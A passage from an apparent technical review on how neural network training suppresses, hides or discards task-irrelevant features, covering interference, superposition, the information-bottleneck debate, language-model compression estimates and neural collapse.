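In the table, colour disappears from h₁ because it was disturbing the output there. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove a general version of this. Suppose a network has to predict n outputs, and the input also contains a feature B that is independent of everything those outputs depend on. Let ξ be B's strength minus its average, σ² its variance, and v the vector by which B enters the representation. The predictions are then

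r̂ = f₀(r) + C(r)vξ

where r is the list of features the network must predict, f₀(r) is what it would predict if B stayed at its average, and C(r) describes how the outputs respond to changes in the representation. The average squared error is

L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv, where H is the average of CᵀC

The proof expands the squared error. Without B the predictions have some error a, and with B the error is a + Cvξ. The square of this is the sum of a², a cross term containing ξ, and ξ² times the square of Cv. The cross term averages zero because ξ averages zero and is independent of r, so B can't cancel any existing error and can only add to it.

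In the shape-and-colour example, n and σ² are both 1, and the extra loss is the square of colour's coefficient in h₁.

If gradient descent updates only v, the components of v shrink exponentially, each at a rate proportional to the matching eigenvalue of H. Each eigenvalue grows with the square of the outputs' response to its direction, so a readout weight of 0.1 makes a component decay 100 times more slowly than a weight of 1. Directions with an eigenvalue of zero form the *kernel* of H. The outputs don't respond to these directions, so any part of B in the kernel stays unchanged.

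The theorem depends on B's independence. If B is correlated with a needed feature, the network can use B as evidence about that feature, and keeping some of B may lower the loss. The theorem also assumes that f₀ and C stay fixed, but in real training they change along with v.

### Superposition

A network could avoid this interference by giving each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others, but a layer with four numbers has only four such directions. Networks can represent more features by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. This works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, so two overlapping features seldom occur together.

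Two features can share one axis. If A pushes a number up and B pushes it down, one readout can recover A from positive values and another can recover B from negative values. This fails only when both features are present. Training can produce such pairs without anyone imposing them. Samanta and colleagues trained 1,200 small networks to reconstruct their inputs and found A and B in nearly opposite directions in 5% of runs when the two occurred independently, and in 48% when they never occurred together. However, keeping them apart in the data also made each feature slightly rarer.

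Masip and colleagues measure how much of a layer a feature has to itself with its *allocated capacity*:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

where φᵢ is the vector of feature i and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features of equal length in opposite directions have 0.5 each. If B then shrinks to a tenth of its length, its capacity falls to 0.01 and A's rises to 0.99. Weakening an unneeded feature therefore makes the needed ones easier to read, and this benefit is the source of the pressure to remove it.

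Shared directions also limit later edits to the network. If A and B point in exactly opposite directions, no linear operation can delete B's contribution and keep A's. When Samanta and colleagues used LEACE, a linear erasure method, to remove B from such networks, the error on A more than doubled.

### Hiding and fading in a small network

The main experiment of Samanta and colleagues compares a network that can only hide a feature with one that can also weaken it. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and reconstructs all 16 from them. Each feature is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. The encoder computes h = Ex, where x lists the features, and the decoder computes

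x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

where U is a table of weights, b a list of constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers gave A and B opposite vectors of length 0.2. They trained the decoder to reconstruct the inputs, then added a penalty on the square of B's output and continued training.

They measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a random input containing B gets a higher score than a random input without it, counting ties as half. A useless detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

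With the encoder frozen, the penalty reduced the AUROC of B's output to 0.505 across 100 networks. Restoring a single number, the bias that B's output had before suppression, raised it to 0.815. In a matched set of 30 networks, AUROC was 0.853 before suppression and 0.820 after the bias was restored. Training had mainly pushed B's score below zero, where ReLU outputs zero, but the scores before ReLU still mostly ranked inputs with B above those without it. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, however, the restored output caught only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

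The loss didn't require this much suppression. Reproducing B at 1/17 of its normal size would have minimized the loss, which included both B's reconstruction error and the penalty. AUROC would then have stayed the same, because shrinking every score by the same factor keeps their order.

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value increased B's output, but that output responded more strongly to A than to B (AUROC 0.159), so a larger output alone does not show recovery.

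Letting the encoder train as well changed the result:

| Encoder's learning rate relative to the decoder's | Length of B's vector | Linear probe for B (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 0.2000 | 0.867 |
| 0.01 | 0.1623 | 0.806 |
| 0.1 | 0.0126 | 0.528 |
| 1 | 0.0023 | 0.511 |

At equal learning rates, restoring the old bias did not help (0.501). None of these runs used weight decay, so the loss must have shrunk B's vector. But the loss included both the penalty on B and the errors of the other 15 outputs, and either could have caused the shrinkage.

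To separate them, the researchers unfroze the encoders of 30 suppressed networks and trained copies of each network for 5,000 steps on different parts of the loss. They used a linear probe and a probe made of decision trees, which can find nonlinear patterns. They also tested the tree probe after adding noise to the representation, equal to 10% of the typical size the representation had before suppression.

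| Further training | Length of B's vector | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Other 15 outputs, B present as usual | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| Other 15 outputs, B set to zero in the inputs | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

Training the other outputs shrank B's vector by a factor of 80, even though the loss did not include B's own output. When B never appeared in the inputs, it could not interfere with the other outputs, and its vector stayed exactly the same length. This is good evidence that interference causes the shrinkage, as the theorem predicts.

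In the control with B set to zero, the linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.702 although B's vector hadn't changed. The vectors of the other features had moved, which made B harder to pick out with a weighted sum. The tree probe's score hardly changed.

B was attenuated but still present, since the tree probe scored 0.718 without noise. This is probably partly because about 21% of inputs contain none of the other 15 features, and for those h is exactly zero without B and very slightly different from zero with it. A decoder that used only this difference would score about 0.68, and a little noise would ruin it.

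How far a feature can recover also depends on which other parts of the network were free to change. When the researchers put a trainable layer between the frozen encoder and the output, restoring the bias raised AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538, because suppression had altered the middle layer too. In another version, they replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that doesn't cut negative scores off completely. Suppression made B's output about 20 times smaller but left its AUROC at 0.851, so B could still be detected from the output nearly as well as before.

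This is a toy model. The researchers knew exactly which input was B, made it independent of the rest and mostly used a linear encoder. In language, almost any topic is correlated with others, so B would often be partly useful. The paper's test on a small transformer adds little evidence. Raising the bias for a suppressed token raised its probability, but this follows from simple algebra, and the test did not show that the model had become better at recognising when the token belonged. Samanta and colleagues say that their results don't establish how unlearning works in large language models.

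Masip and colleagues found some evidence of fading in a more realistic network, an image transformer trained on five tasks in a row, each with two classes of photographs. They tracked the features that mattered most for each task and found that later training mostly shortened those features' vectors. Rebuilding the readouts to match the changed vectors restored accuracy for only one of the earlier tasks. If the old readouts had merely been pointing the wrong way, this should have restored the rest too. The study was small, and in two earlier layers the same kind of features grew stronger.

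### Information that training picks up and later drops

Because training uses small random batches, each gradient differs somewhat from the average over the whole dataset. This noise can remove features that the average gradient would leave in place.

*Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2020) tracks what a network retains as it learns. In one task, the input is a board of red and green squares with a red target on one side and a green target on the other. The network must answer with the side of the target that matches the board's dominant colour. It needs the colour to work out the side, but not afterwards. When the network was trained without weight decay, a small nonlinear decoder could extract one bit about the side from its last layer and practically nothing about the colour.

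They then trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten numbered classes, to predict only whether the class number was odd or even. Information about the exact class rose at first, although predicting the labels did not require it. Around the hundredth pass through the data it fell again, until the last layer contained no information about the class beyond whether its number was odd or even.

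The fall in extra information happened with batches of 128 examples or fewer and high initial learning rates. With larger batches, or with a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the network picked up the extra information and kept it. All these networks had the same labels and loss, so the objective alone didn't decide what they discarded.

The pattern doesn't always hold. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes in 20 groups, a network trained to name the group ended up with little extra information about the class, but that information did not visibly rise and then fall. When Kleinman and colleagues first trained networks to report the colour of the board and then switched them to reporting the side, some colour information remained in the last layer at the end of training.

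Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, offer a mechanism for such losses. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average factor is 1.05, which suggests growth. But one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.9, so after 100 steps it has typically shrunk to about 0.5% of its starting value. Noise has this effect when it is proportional to the weight itself, because the closer the weight gets to zero, the less there is to push it away again. In continuous time, a weight θ that follows

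dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dB

where μ is the average growth rate, ζ the strength of the noise and B a random walk, collapses to zero whenever μ < ζ²/2.

In a simplified two-layer linear network, Chen and colleagues show that the noise prevents the network from learning any pattern whose signal in the data is below ηζ²/2, where η is the learning rate. An irrelevant feature has no signal, so it always falls below this threshold. They also found that higher learning rates typically left real image networks with fewer distinct neurons. Changing the batch size had more complicated effects, which is less consistent with the results on CIFAR-10. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) likewise found that large steps favour sparse representations without any explicit penalty.

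With a single readout w, the gradient from each example lies along w, so a component perpendicular to w gets no gradient and therefore no gradient noise, unless w turns towards it.

### Networks whose features barely change

All of these pressures require the representation to change, but in some networks it hardly does. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) describes the extreme case, called the *lazy* regime. In one mathematical limit of very wide layers, tiny adjustments spread over many weights are enough to fit the data, so the features stay close to their random starting values. In the opposite, *rich* regime, the features change substantially. Besides width, the factors that affect which regime a network is in include the size of the initial weights, the learning rate and the readout weights, according to *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025).

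Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2020), in *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*, compared the lazy and rich regimes on data whose labels depend on only some directions of the input. In the lazy regime, the network stayed as sensitive to the irrelevant directions as it was before training. In the rich regime, the weights on the relevant directions outgrew the others by a factor of about √p, where p is the number of training examples. The factor is limited because, in a finite sample, an irrelevant direction has a chance correlation of about 1/√p with the label. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022) reports the same contrast for networks that judged pictures of trees by leafiness in one context and by branchiness in another. Rich networks compressed whichever property was irrelevant, while lazy ones preserved the layout of the inputs.

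Rich training can also strengthen a feature that has nothing to do with the answer. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a two-layer ReLU network that sorts inputs into two classes. Suppose a background feature has the same positive average strength in both classes. In a linear network, examples of one class push a unit's weight on that feature up in proportion to this average, examples of the other class push it down by the same amount, and the two cancel. But a ReLU unit passes on a gradient only when it is active, and during training most units come to respond mainly to one class. The pushes from the two classes then no longer cancel, so the unit's weight on the background grows along with its weights on the useful features.

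The network learned background features it did not need, even with weight decay. It did well on data like its training data but failed when the background changed, because the change lowered the activity of the units that also carried the useful features. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of the same thing in a deep network. When they put red borders, unrelated to the class, around CIFAR-10 photographs, the features the network learned visibly changed colour.

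## The information bottleneck and the dispute over compression

According to the *information bottleneck* theory of deep learning, a network first learns to predict the right answers and then discards information about its inputs that it doesn't need for those answers. If this were true in general, ordinary training would remove irrelevant information by itself. Critics have shown that the theory's exact measure of this information can't fall in most networks, and that the early experiments actually measured how closely a layer groups its inputs. Many networks do form such groups, but an ordinary loss doesn't penalise a network for keeping irrelevant information.

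### A price on information

The theory starts from a definition of the best representation. If X is the input, Y the right answer and Z the representation, the best Z minimises

I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z)

The first term is the number of bits Z carries about the input, and I(Y;Z) is the number it carries about the answer. The coefficient β sets how many bits about the input are worth keeping to gain one bit about the answer.

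Suppose the inputs are red and blue squares and circles, all equally common, and the task is to name the shape:

| What Z contains | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | Total at β = 2 | Total at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 | 1.5 |
| Shape only | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |

At β = 2, the best representation contains only the shape. At β = 0.5, the penalty for storing the shape exceeds the benefit, so the best representation is empty. Storing colour adds one bit to the penalty and brings no benefit at any β.

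Statisticians call a representation *sufficient* if it preserves everything the input reveals about the answer. Even a plain copy of the input is sufficient, so *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023) adds the stricter idea of a *minimal* sufficient statistic, which can be computed from any other sufficient statistic. In this example, it is the shape alone. Most real data has no exact minimal sufficient statistic, so the bottleneck formula uses a trade-off instead.

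Tishby and Zaslavsky applied the formula to each layer of a network and gave a reason for the network to compress its inputs. With n training examples, the upper bound on the error in estimating I(Y;Z) is proportional to K/√n, where K is the effective number of different values Z can take. K is roughly 2 to the power I(X;Z), so cutting I(X;Z) from 10 bits to 5 shrinks the bound by a factor of 32. They concluded that hidden layers must compress the input to do well on new examples, though they saw no reason to believe existing training methods would reach the optimum.

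### Two phases in the information plane

The *information plane* is a graph with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Y;Z) on the vertical axis. Each layer is a point on the graph, and the point moves as the network trains.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked these points in small networks. Their main network sorted the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary inputs into two classes. Its units used tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. To estimate the information, the researchers divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into.

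They reported a short *fitting* phase, in which the layers gained information about both the input and the answer, followed by a long *compression* phase, in which the layers lost information about the input. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that this result was surprising because the loss contains no compression term.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to the randomness of training on small batches. Once the error is small, the average gradient becomes smaller than its variation from batch to batch, and the weights start to change mostly at random. They argued that these random changes make the input as uncertain as possible, given the layer's activations, without raising the training error. They also linked the compression to good performance on new data.

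### The exact quantity is infinite or constant

Suppose an input x can be any real number and a unit computes z = tanh(wx), with w not zero. Anyone who knows w can recover x from z to every decimal place. A real number has infinitely many decimal places, so I(X;Z) is infinite.

Amjad and Geiger (2018) prove this for whole networks in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*. If the inputs vary continuously and the units use a function such as tanh or leaky ReLU, then I(X;Z) is infinite at every hidden layer for almost every choice of weights. Ordinary ReLU can be an exception because it replaces all negative numbers with zero, whereas leaky ReLU only shrinks them.

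*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) assumes a finite set of possible inputs, as on a real computer, which makes the information finite. But the information still can't fall gradually. With 4,096 equally likely patterns and tanh units, almost every choice of weights gives each pattern its own activations, so I(X;Z) is exactly 12 bits at every layer before, during and after training. It can change only if two patterns produce exactly the same activations. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem about prompts rests on the same reasoning.

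Amjad and Geiger also point out that gradient descent can't minimise the quantity, because it stays constant between sudden jumps and so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. They add that, like any mutual information, it doesn't measure how easy the information is to use, so it can't favour a representation that separates the classes with a simple threshold over one that needs a complicated rule.

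So the falling curves from 2017 can't have shown a fall in I(X;Z). *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) recalculated them with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves flattened out at 12 bits.

### What the bins do to a single unit

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, explain the falling curves with a single unit. The input x comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit computes h = tanh(wx). Let T be the bin that h falls into. The input fully determines the bin, so the measured information is simply the entropy of T:

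I(X;T) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that h lands in bin i. The table gives this quantity for 30 bins between −1 and 1, and for a ReLU unit with bins of the same width but no upper limit.

| Weight w | Measured information, tanh | Measured information, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 bits | 1.1 bits |
| 1 | 4.9 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 10 | 2.0 bits | 5.1 bits |
| 100 | 1.2 bits | 6.8 bits |

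When w is 0.1, the tanh activations fall into a few bins around zero. At 1 they spread over all 30 bins, and at 100 about 99% of them are close enough to −1 or 1 to fall in the two end bins, so the binned value gives little more than the sign of x. The measured information will therefore rise and then fall in a network whose weights start small and end large, as it does in the two phases. The ReLU unit has no upper limit, so its measured information keeps growing. The true information is infinite in every row for both units.

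Larger networks behaved the same way. Saxe and colleagues reran the 2017 experiment with their own copy of the network and saw both phases with tanh, but with ReLU the information about the input only rose. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, again only the tanh layers compressed. Two other standard ways of estimating the information gave similar results.

The evidence also went against the other two claims. Networks trained on the whole dataset at once, which removes the randomness, compressed about as much as networks trained on small batches. Kleinman and colleagues' evidence that small batches can remove surplus information doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because they studied different networks and measured what a decoder could extract about one particular property. Some tanh networks compressed and still overfitted, while some linear networks performed well on new data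 without compressing.

In one of their experiments, they trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which 30 determined the answer and 70 were noise. They calculated the information exactly by assuming some random noise in the hidden layer. The layer's total information about the input rose throughout training, so a graph of the total would have shown no compression. But its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while its information about the relevant ones was still growing. This information fell because the irrelevant inputs added error to the output in this task.

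### Clusters

Even if the bins didn't measure information, the curves still reflected a real change in the network. Goldfeld and colleagues identified this change as *clustering*, in which the representations of inputs with the same label move closer together.

To make I(X;Z) meaningful, they built networks that add random noise to every hidden unit during training and use. The noise blurs nearby activations together, so the information about the input becomes finite and can change. A small amount of noise hardly affects performance. On 10,000 test images from MNIST, an ordinary network made 50 errors on average, a network with noise of standard deviation 0.1 made 51, and one with noise of standard deviation 0.5 made 2,200.

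A single noisy tanh unit shows how clustering lowers the information that activations carry about the input. The input is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the unit must separate 3 from the rest. When the noise is small and the four activations are distinguishable, they carry 2 bits. As the weight grows, the activations for −3 and −1 merge near the lower limit of tanh, leaving about 1.5 bits. The activation for 1 then joins them, leaving about 0.8 bits, just enough to identify the class. If the noise is large, the activations for −3, −1 and 1 are never distinguishable, so the information only rises as the two classes separate.

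The same thing happened in the 12-input network. With noise of 0.005, information in the fifth layer grew while the activations spread out, then fell once they began to cluster. When the researchers constrained the weights to keep them from growing in a way that saturates tanh units, both clustering and compression practically disappeared. Accuracy on new data was slightly higher with the constraint (98%) than without it (97%), which is further evidence that good performance doesn't require compression.

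In ordinary networks without noise, the binned measurement also tracks clustering, and Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies had observed this clustering. But the measurement can miss clustering in a wide layer. In a network for MNIST, they recorded only whether each activation was positive or negative, yet nearly all of the 10,000 test images produced different patterns in every layer throughout training. The distances between activations still showed that the later layers separated images of different digits much better after training than before.

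### What survives of the theory

Results from noisy networks support part of the original claim, because compression in them is a real loss of information. This compression also doesn't depend entirely on tanh. Goldfeld and colleagues constructed a small leaky ReLU network that compresses even though its units' outputs have no upper limit, and they saw compression in a network with no nonlinear functions. The choice of activation function evidently affects when clusters form, but Saxe and colleagues' contrast between tanh and ReLU does not always hold.

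Estimating the information in a large noisy network is difficult because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with layer width. In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov and colleagues (2024) work around this by compressing both the inputs and the activations into short codes, then estimating the information between the codes. When they applied the method to an image classifier, with codes of four numbers, they found no clear large-scale compression phase. Information rose and fell several times, and the number of phases seemed to differ between layers. The first switch from fitting to compression coincided with a faster fall in the loss, whereas under the original theory, compression should begin when the loss has nearly stopped falling.

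Some researchers still use the two-phase picture. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) compares the timing of compression with that of *grokking*, in which a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted the training examples. The comparison may be useful, but it is still unclear what the information measurements mean.

### Language models as lossy compression

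The most ambitious recent defence of the compression theory, *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026), argues that training a language model is like making an MP3 file, which keeps the sounds people can hear and drops most of the rest.

The usual bins would take far too much memory for a large model, so they use a *soft-entropy* estimator. It scales every activation vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and compares it with 100 random directions w₁ to w₁₀₀. The vector z then gets a share of each direction:

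pᵢ(z) = exp(cos(z, wᵢ)/ε) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z, wⱼ)/ε)

where the cosine is larger the closer two directions are, and ε controls how sharply the estimator distinguishes them. Averaging these shares over all tokens in a text sample gives one distribution per layer. The estimator computes its entropy, divides by the largest possible value, and averages over layers to get H(Z). It then repeats the calculation for each label x, using only the tokens with that label, and takes the difference:

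I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σₓ P(x) H(Z|X = x)

In principle, X should be the entire text before a given point and Y the entire text after it. But almost every long text occurs only once, so I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) cannot be estimated this way. Conklin and colleagues instead use short windows for X, either the current token alone or sequences of two, three or four tokens, and windows of the same length for Y. They call I(X;Z) *complexity* and I(Y;Z) *expressivity*.

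They applied this to OLMo2, a family of open models whose developers released copies of the weights from many stages of training. They used 10,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages. In the model with 7 billion weights, information about the following text rose first. Around the time the loss began to level off, information about the preceding text started to fall, and kept falling slowly for most of training. The pattern was the same with 50 reference directions instead of 100, and with two other sets of text. The model with 32 billion weights showed a similar pattern.

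The 1-billion model completed the first phase but didn't compress afterwards. Its measurements oscillated and moved slowly away from the theoretical limit. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress data of a given complexity. Their results for other model families fit an explanation based on both size and the amount of training data. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion weights and 11 trillion training tokens, also didn't approach the limit. A 1.4-billion model from the Pythia family did compress, though it was trained on only about 0.3 trillion tokens. Pythia's 6.9-billion model was still expanding after the same amount of data.

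### Closeness to the limit and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families. They divided each model's expressivity by its complexity, a ratio they call *optimality*, and compared this ratio with the model's average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The figures below are rank correlations, and the first three were measured on single tokens.

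| Measurement | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Complexity, I(X;Z) | −0.38 |
| Expressivity, I(Y;Z) | 0.08 |
| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Information about which of two responses people prefer | 0.76 |

A correlation of 0.52 is substantial, but it doesn't show that compression causes better performance. Models in the same family share data and methods, so the 47 models aren't independent cases. The ratio had almost no correlation (0.07) with the benchmark for following precise instructions.

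The information about preferences comes from pairs of responses that people labelled as preferred or rejected. Conklin and colleagues report that post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give responses people like, can increase this information while hardly changing complexity. Post-trained models in the Llama family consistently had more of it. The same was true of third-generation Gemma models, but earlier generations showed no significant pattern. Where this increase occurs, post-training changes some of what the representations encode and leaves the broad compression from pre-training in place.

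The measurements don't fully support the word "optimal". The limit in the study is the line I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z), which follows from the data processing inequality. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that this line is generally looser than the true bottleneck limit, which they couldn't compute for vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. If 10% of the shape labels in the earlier example of squares and circles were wrong at random, a representation that contained only the shape would still have 1 bit about the input, but just 0.53 bits about the label. Its ratio would be 0.53, even though nothing more could be removed without losing information about the label. The next word of a text is also uncertain, so a model's distance from the line doesn't show how much surplus information it still carries.

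Longer windows also make the data sparser, which pushes the ratio of the two information estimates towards 1. If every four-token sequence occurred only once in the sample, each would label a single vector, and the two estimates would be equal for any model. Conklin and colleagues consider their four-token results unreliable for lack of data, but judge the three-token results sound because the estimates settle after about 5,000 passages.

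### How a network can be lossy and injective

The theorem that different prompts almost surely lead to different states doesn't contradict the finding of lossy compression, because the two concern different quantities. Under the theorem, two states are different if they differ at all, however slightly, while the soft-entropy estimator only measures differences in direction large enough to shift a vector's shares among 100 reference points.

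In the earlier two-number example, shrinking the colour number from 1 to 0.01 leaves the exact information unchanged. But the directions of a red and a blue square then differ by only about one degree, so a coarse measurement barely distinguishes them. The MNIST network is a real example of this, since it gave almost every image its own pattern but still grouped images by digit.

The short windows create another way for both to be true. Suppose two prompts end in the word "bank", one about a river and one about money. Early in training, the model may give "bank" much the same vector in both. Later it may give the two uses very different vectors. The vector then carries more information about the context, but the token-level estimate of I(X;Z) can fall, because the current token now predicts the vector's direction less well. The correlations across the 47 models fit this account: in better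 models, a smaller share of the information was about the current token and a larger share was about the few tokens before it. Some of what the study calls forgetting may therefore be a change in which part of the prompt the representation emphasises.

Nobody can recover the frequencies dropped from an MP3 file, but a better decoder could still find information in a language model that a coarse measurement no longer detects. That information may be weakened, or it may concern something the labels don't cover.

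### What ordinary losses reward

The usual loss for classification and next-word prediction does reward I(Y;Z). If L is the average loss in bits, then for any layer that the output depends on,

I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − L

because the rest of the network is one possible decoder, and no decoder can reduce the uncertainty about Y below what Z leaves. With ten equally common classes, H(Y) is 3.32 bits, so a loss of 0.1 bits guarantees that the layer carries at least 3.22 bits about the answer.

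The loss contains no term for I(X;Z). In the example with squares and circles, a representation of shape alone and a representation of shape and colour both allow a loss of zero, although the bottleneck formula scores the first one bit better. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) points out that when the input fully determines the answer, every layer of a network that makes no errors has all the information about the answer. The layers can therefore differ in how much else they contain without any trade-off against prediction. Any pressure to remove the extra information has to come from elsewhere, such as weight decay or interference between features.

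Engineers can also build compression into the training objective. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the *variational* information bottleneck, which trains a network with random representations and has improved both performance on new data and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. Amjad and Geiger attribute such successes to the added noise and to replacing the original formula with one that gradient descent can handle. For language models, *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* proposes minimising the entropy of the representations while keeping prediction as good as possible. Its training method, which alternates between the two goals, halved a measure of that entropy in GPT-2 and improved the prediction loss by 4.8%, so in that experiment ordinary training had left representations that could be compressed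 much further.

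## Classification training and neural collapse

Late in training, a classifier's last layer produces almost the same list of numbers for every training example with the same label. Researchers call this *neural collapse*. If the collapse were complete, the layer would contain only the label, and training would have removed everything the task doesn't need. In practice, small differences remain within each class, and they are often enough to recover information that the labels left out. Earlier layers retain much more of this information.

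### The four properties

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three kinds of network on seven datasets and kept going after the networks had stopped making errors on their training examples. The loss can still fall at that stage, because the network can become more confident in its right answers. They found four things happening together:

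- The representations of training examples in the same class converge to their average (NC1).
- The class averages move to equal distances from the overall average and as far from one another as possible, so three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron (NC2).
- The readout's weights for each class line up with that class's average (NC3).
- The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest average (NC4).

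Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, give the usual measure of the first property:

NC₁ = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Here C is the number of classes, Σ_W describes how representations vary around their own class average, and Σ_B describes how the class averages vary around the overall average. Tr sums the diagonal entries of a matrix, and † marks a pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is not zero and gives zero in the others. If a representation is a single number, NC₁ is the variance within classes divided by C times the variance between them.

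This measure can miss a lot. The averages of C classes differ in at most C − 1 directions, and the formula ignores variation in all the others. In the earlier example with shape at ±1 and colour at ±1, the averages for squares and circles are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). NC₁ is then exactly zero, although colour is at full strength. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, use a ratio that counts every direction:

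(average of ‖h − μ_y‖²) / (average of ‖μ_c − μ‖²)

where μ_y is the average for the example's own class, μ_c runs over all the class averages, and μ is the overall average. This ratio is 1 for colour at ±1 and 0.0001 for colour at ±0.01.

### Why averaging a class lowers the loss

Suppose that training could choose every representation h_i freely, instead of having to compute it from an input. Fix the readout's weights W and constants b, and minimise the average over all examples of

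ℓ(Wh_i + b, y_i) + λ‖h_i‖²

where ℓ is a convex loss, such as the usual one for classification, and λ is a positive number that sets the penalty on long representations. Now replace every representation in class c with the class average μ_c. Because ℓ is convex, the loss at the average can't exceed the average loss (Jensen's inequality):

ℓ(Wμ_c + b, c) ≤ average of ℓ(Wh_i + b, c) over the class

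The penalty falls too, by λ times the variance within the class, because

‖μ_c‖² = average of ‖h_i‖² − average of ‖h_i − μ_c‖²

So the total always falls unless each class is already at a single point.

For example, suppose two images of the same class have representations 1 and 3, and the loss for a representation h is ln(1 + e^(−h)). The losses are 0.313 and 0.049, which average 0.181. Moving both representations to 2 lowers the average loss to 0.127 and the average squared representation from 5 to 4.

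The argument depends on the penalty, because averaging away a difference that the readout ignores does not change the loss. Weight decay served the same purpose in the earlier two-number example.

In *On the emergence of simplex symmetry in the final and penultimate layers*, E and Wojtowytsch (2020) prove that the class points form the symmetrical arrangement of NC2 when the length of the representations has an upper limit instead of a penalty. Some restriction on size is necessary because a network that gets every answer right can always lower this loss further by scaling up its scores.

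The assumption that each representation can move independently doesn't hold in real networks. The same weights produce all the representations, so changing the weights to move one image's representation also moves others. E and Wojtowytsch show that networks with a single hidden layer generally don't collapse, even in their outputs. In one of their examples, three inputs lie on a line, with the outer two in one class and the middle one in another. The network can't set its three outputs independently, so the argument above doesn't apply.

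The free-variable model also does not include the images, so it predicts the same collapse for a class of only cats as for a class that mixes cats with ships.

### Ten classes behind five labels

Yang and colleagues tested such mixed classes by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as cats with ships and deer with trucks, and training ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on the five labels alone. By the usual measures, its last layer collapsed into five clusters, but inside each cluster the images of the two original classes stayed apart. Images of the same original class had drawn together early in training, and the merged classes moved towards each other only later.

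Yang and colleagues tried to recover the original classes without using the original labels. They drew a two-dimensional map of each cluster with t-SNE, a method that keeps neighbouring points together, and used a second algorithm to split each map into two groups. They then trained a linear probe on the representations, with the ten groups as its labels. Because the groups had no names, they matched them to the real classes in whichever way gave the highest accuracy. The probe identified the original class of more than 93% of test images, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If each pair of classes had shared a single point, no decoder could have exceeded 50%.

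Even after 1,000 passes through the data, the original division was still visible in the distances between classes and in a map of one cluster, although this is visual evidence and not another accuracy test.

Yang and colleagues got a similar result in the reverse experiment, where they randomly split each class in two and trained on 20 labels. The representations first moved towards ten clusters, and a weaker trace of the ten real classes remained at the end of training.

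Networks separate merged classes better when the classes look different. A network trained on the 20 official groups of similar classes in CIFAR-100 mixed up bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters. It still separated bicycles and motorcycles from the buses, pickup trucks and trains in the same group. A network trained on randomly merged classes separated them much better. This fits Kleinman and colleagues' finding that a network trained on the CIFAR-100 groups kept little extra information about the exact class.

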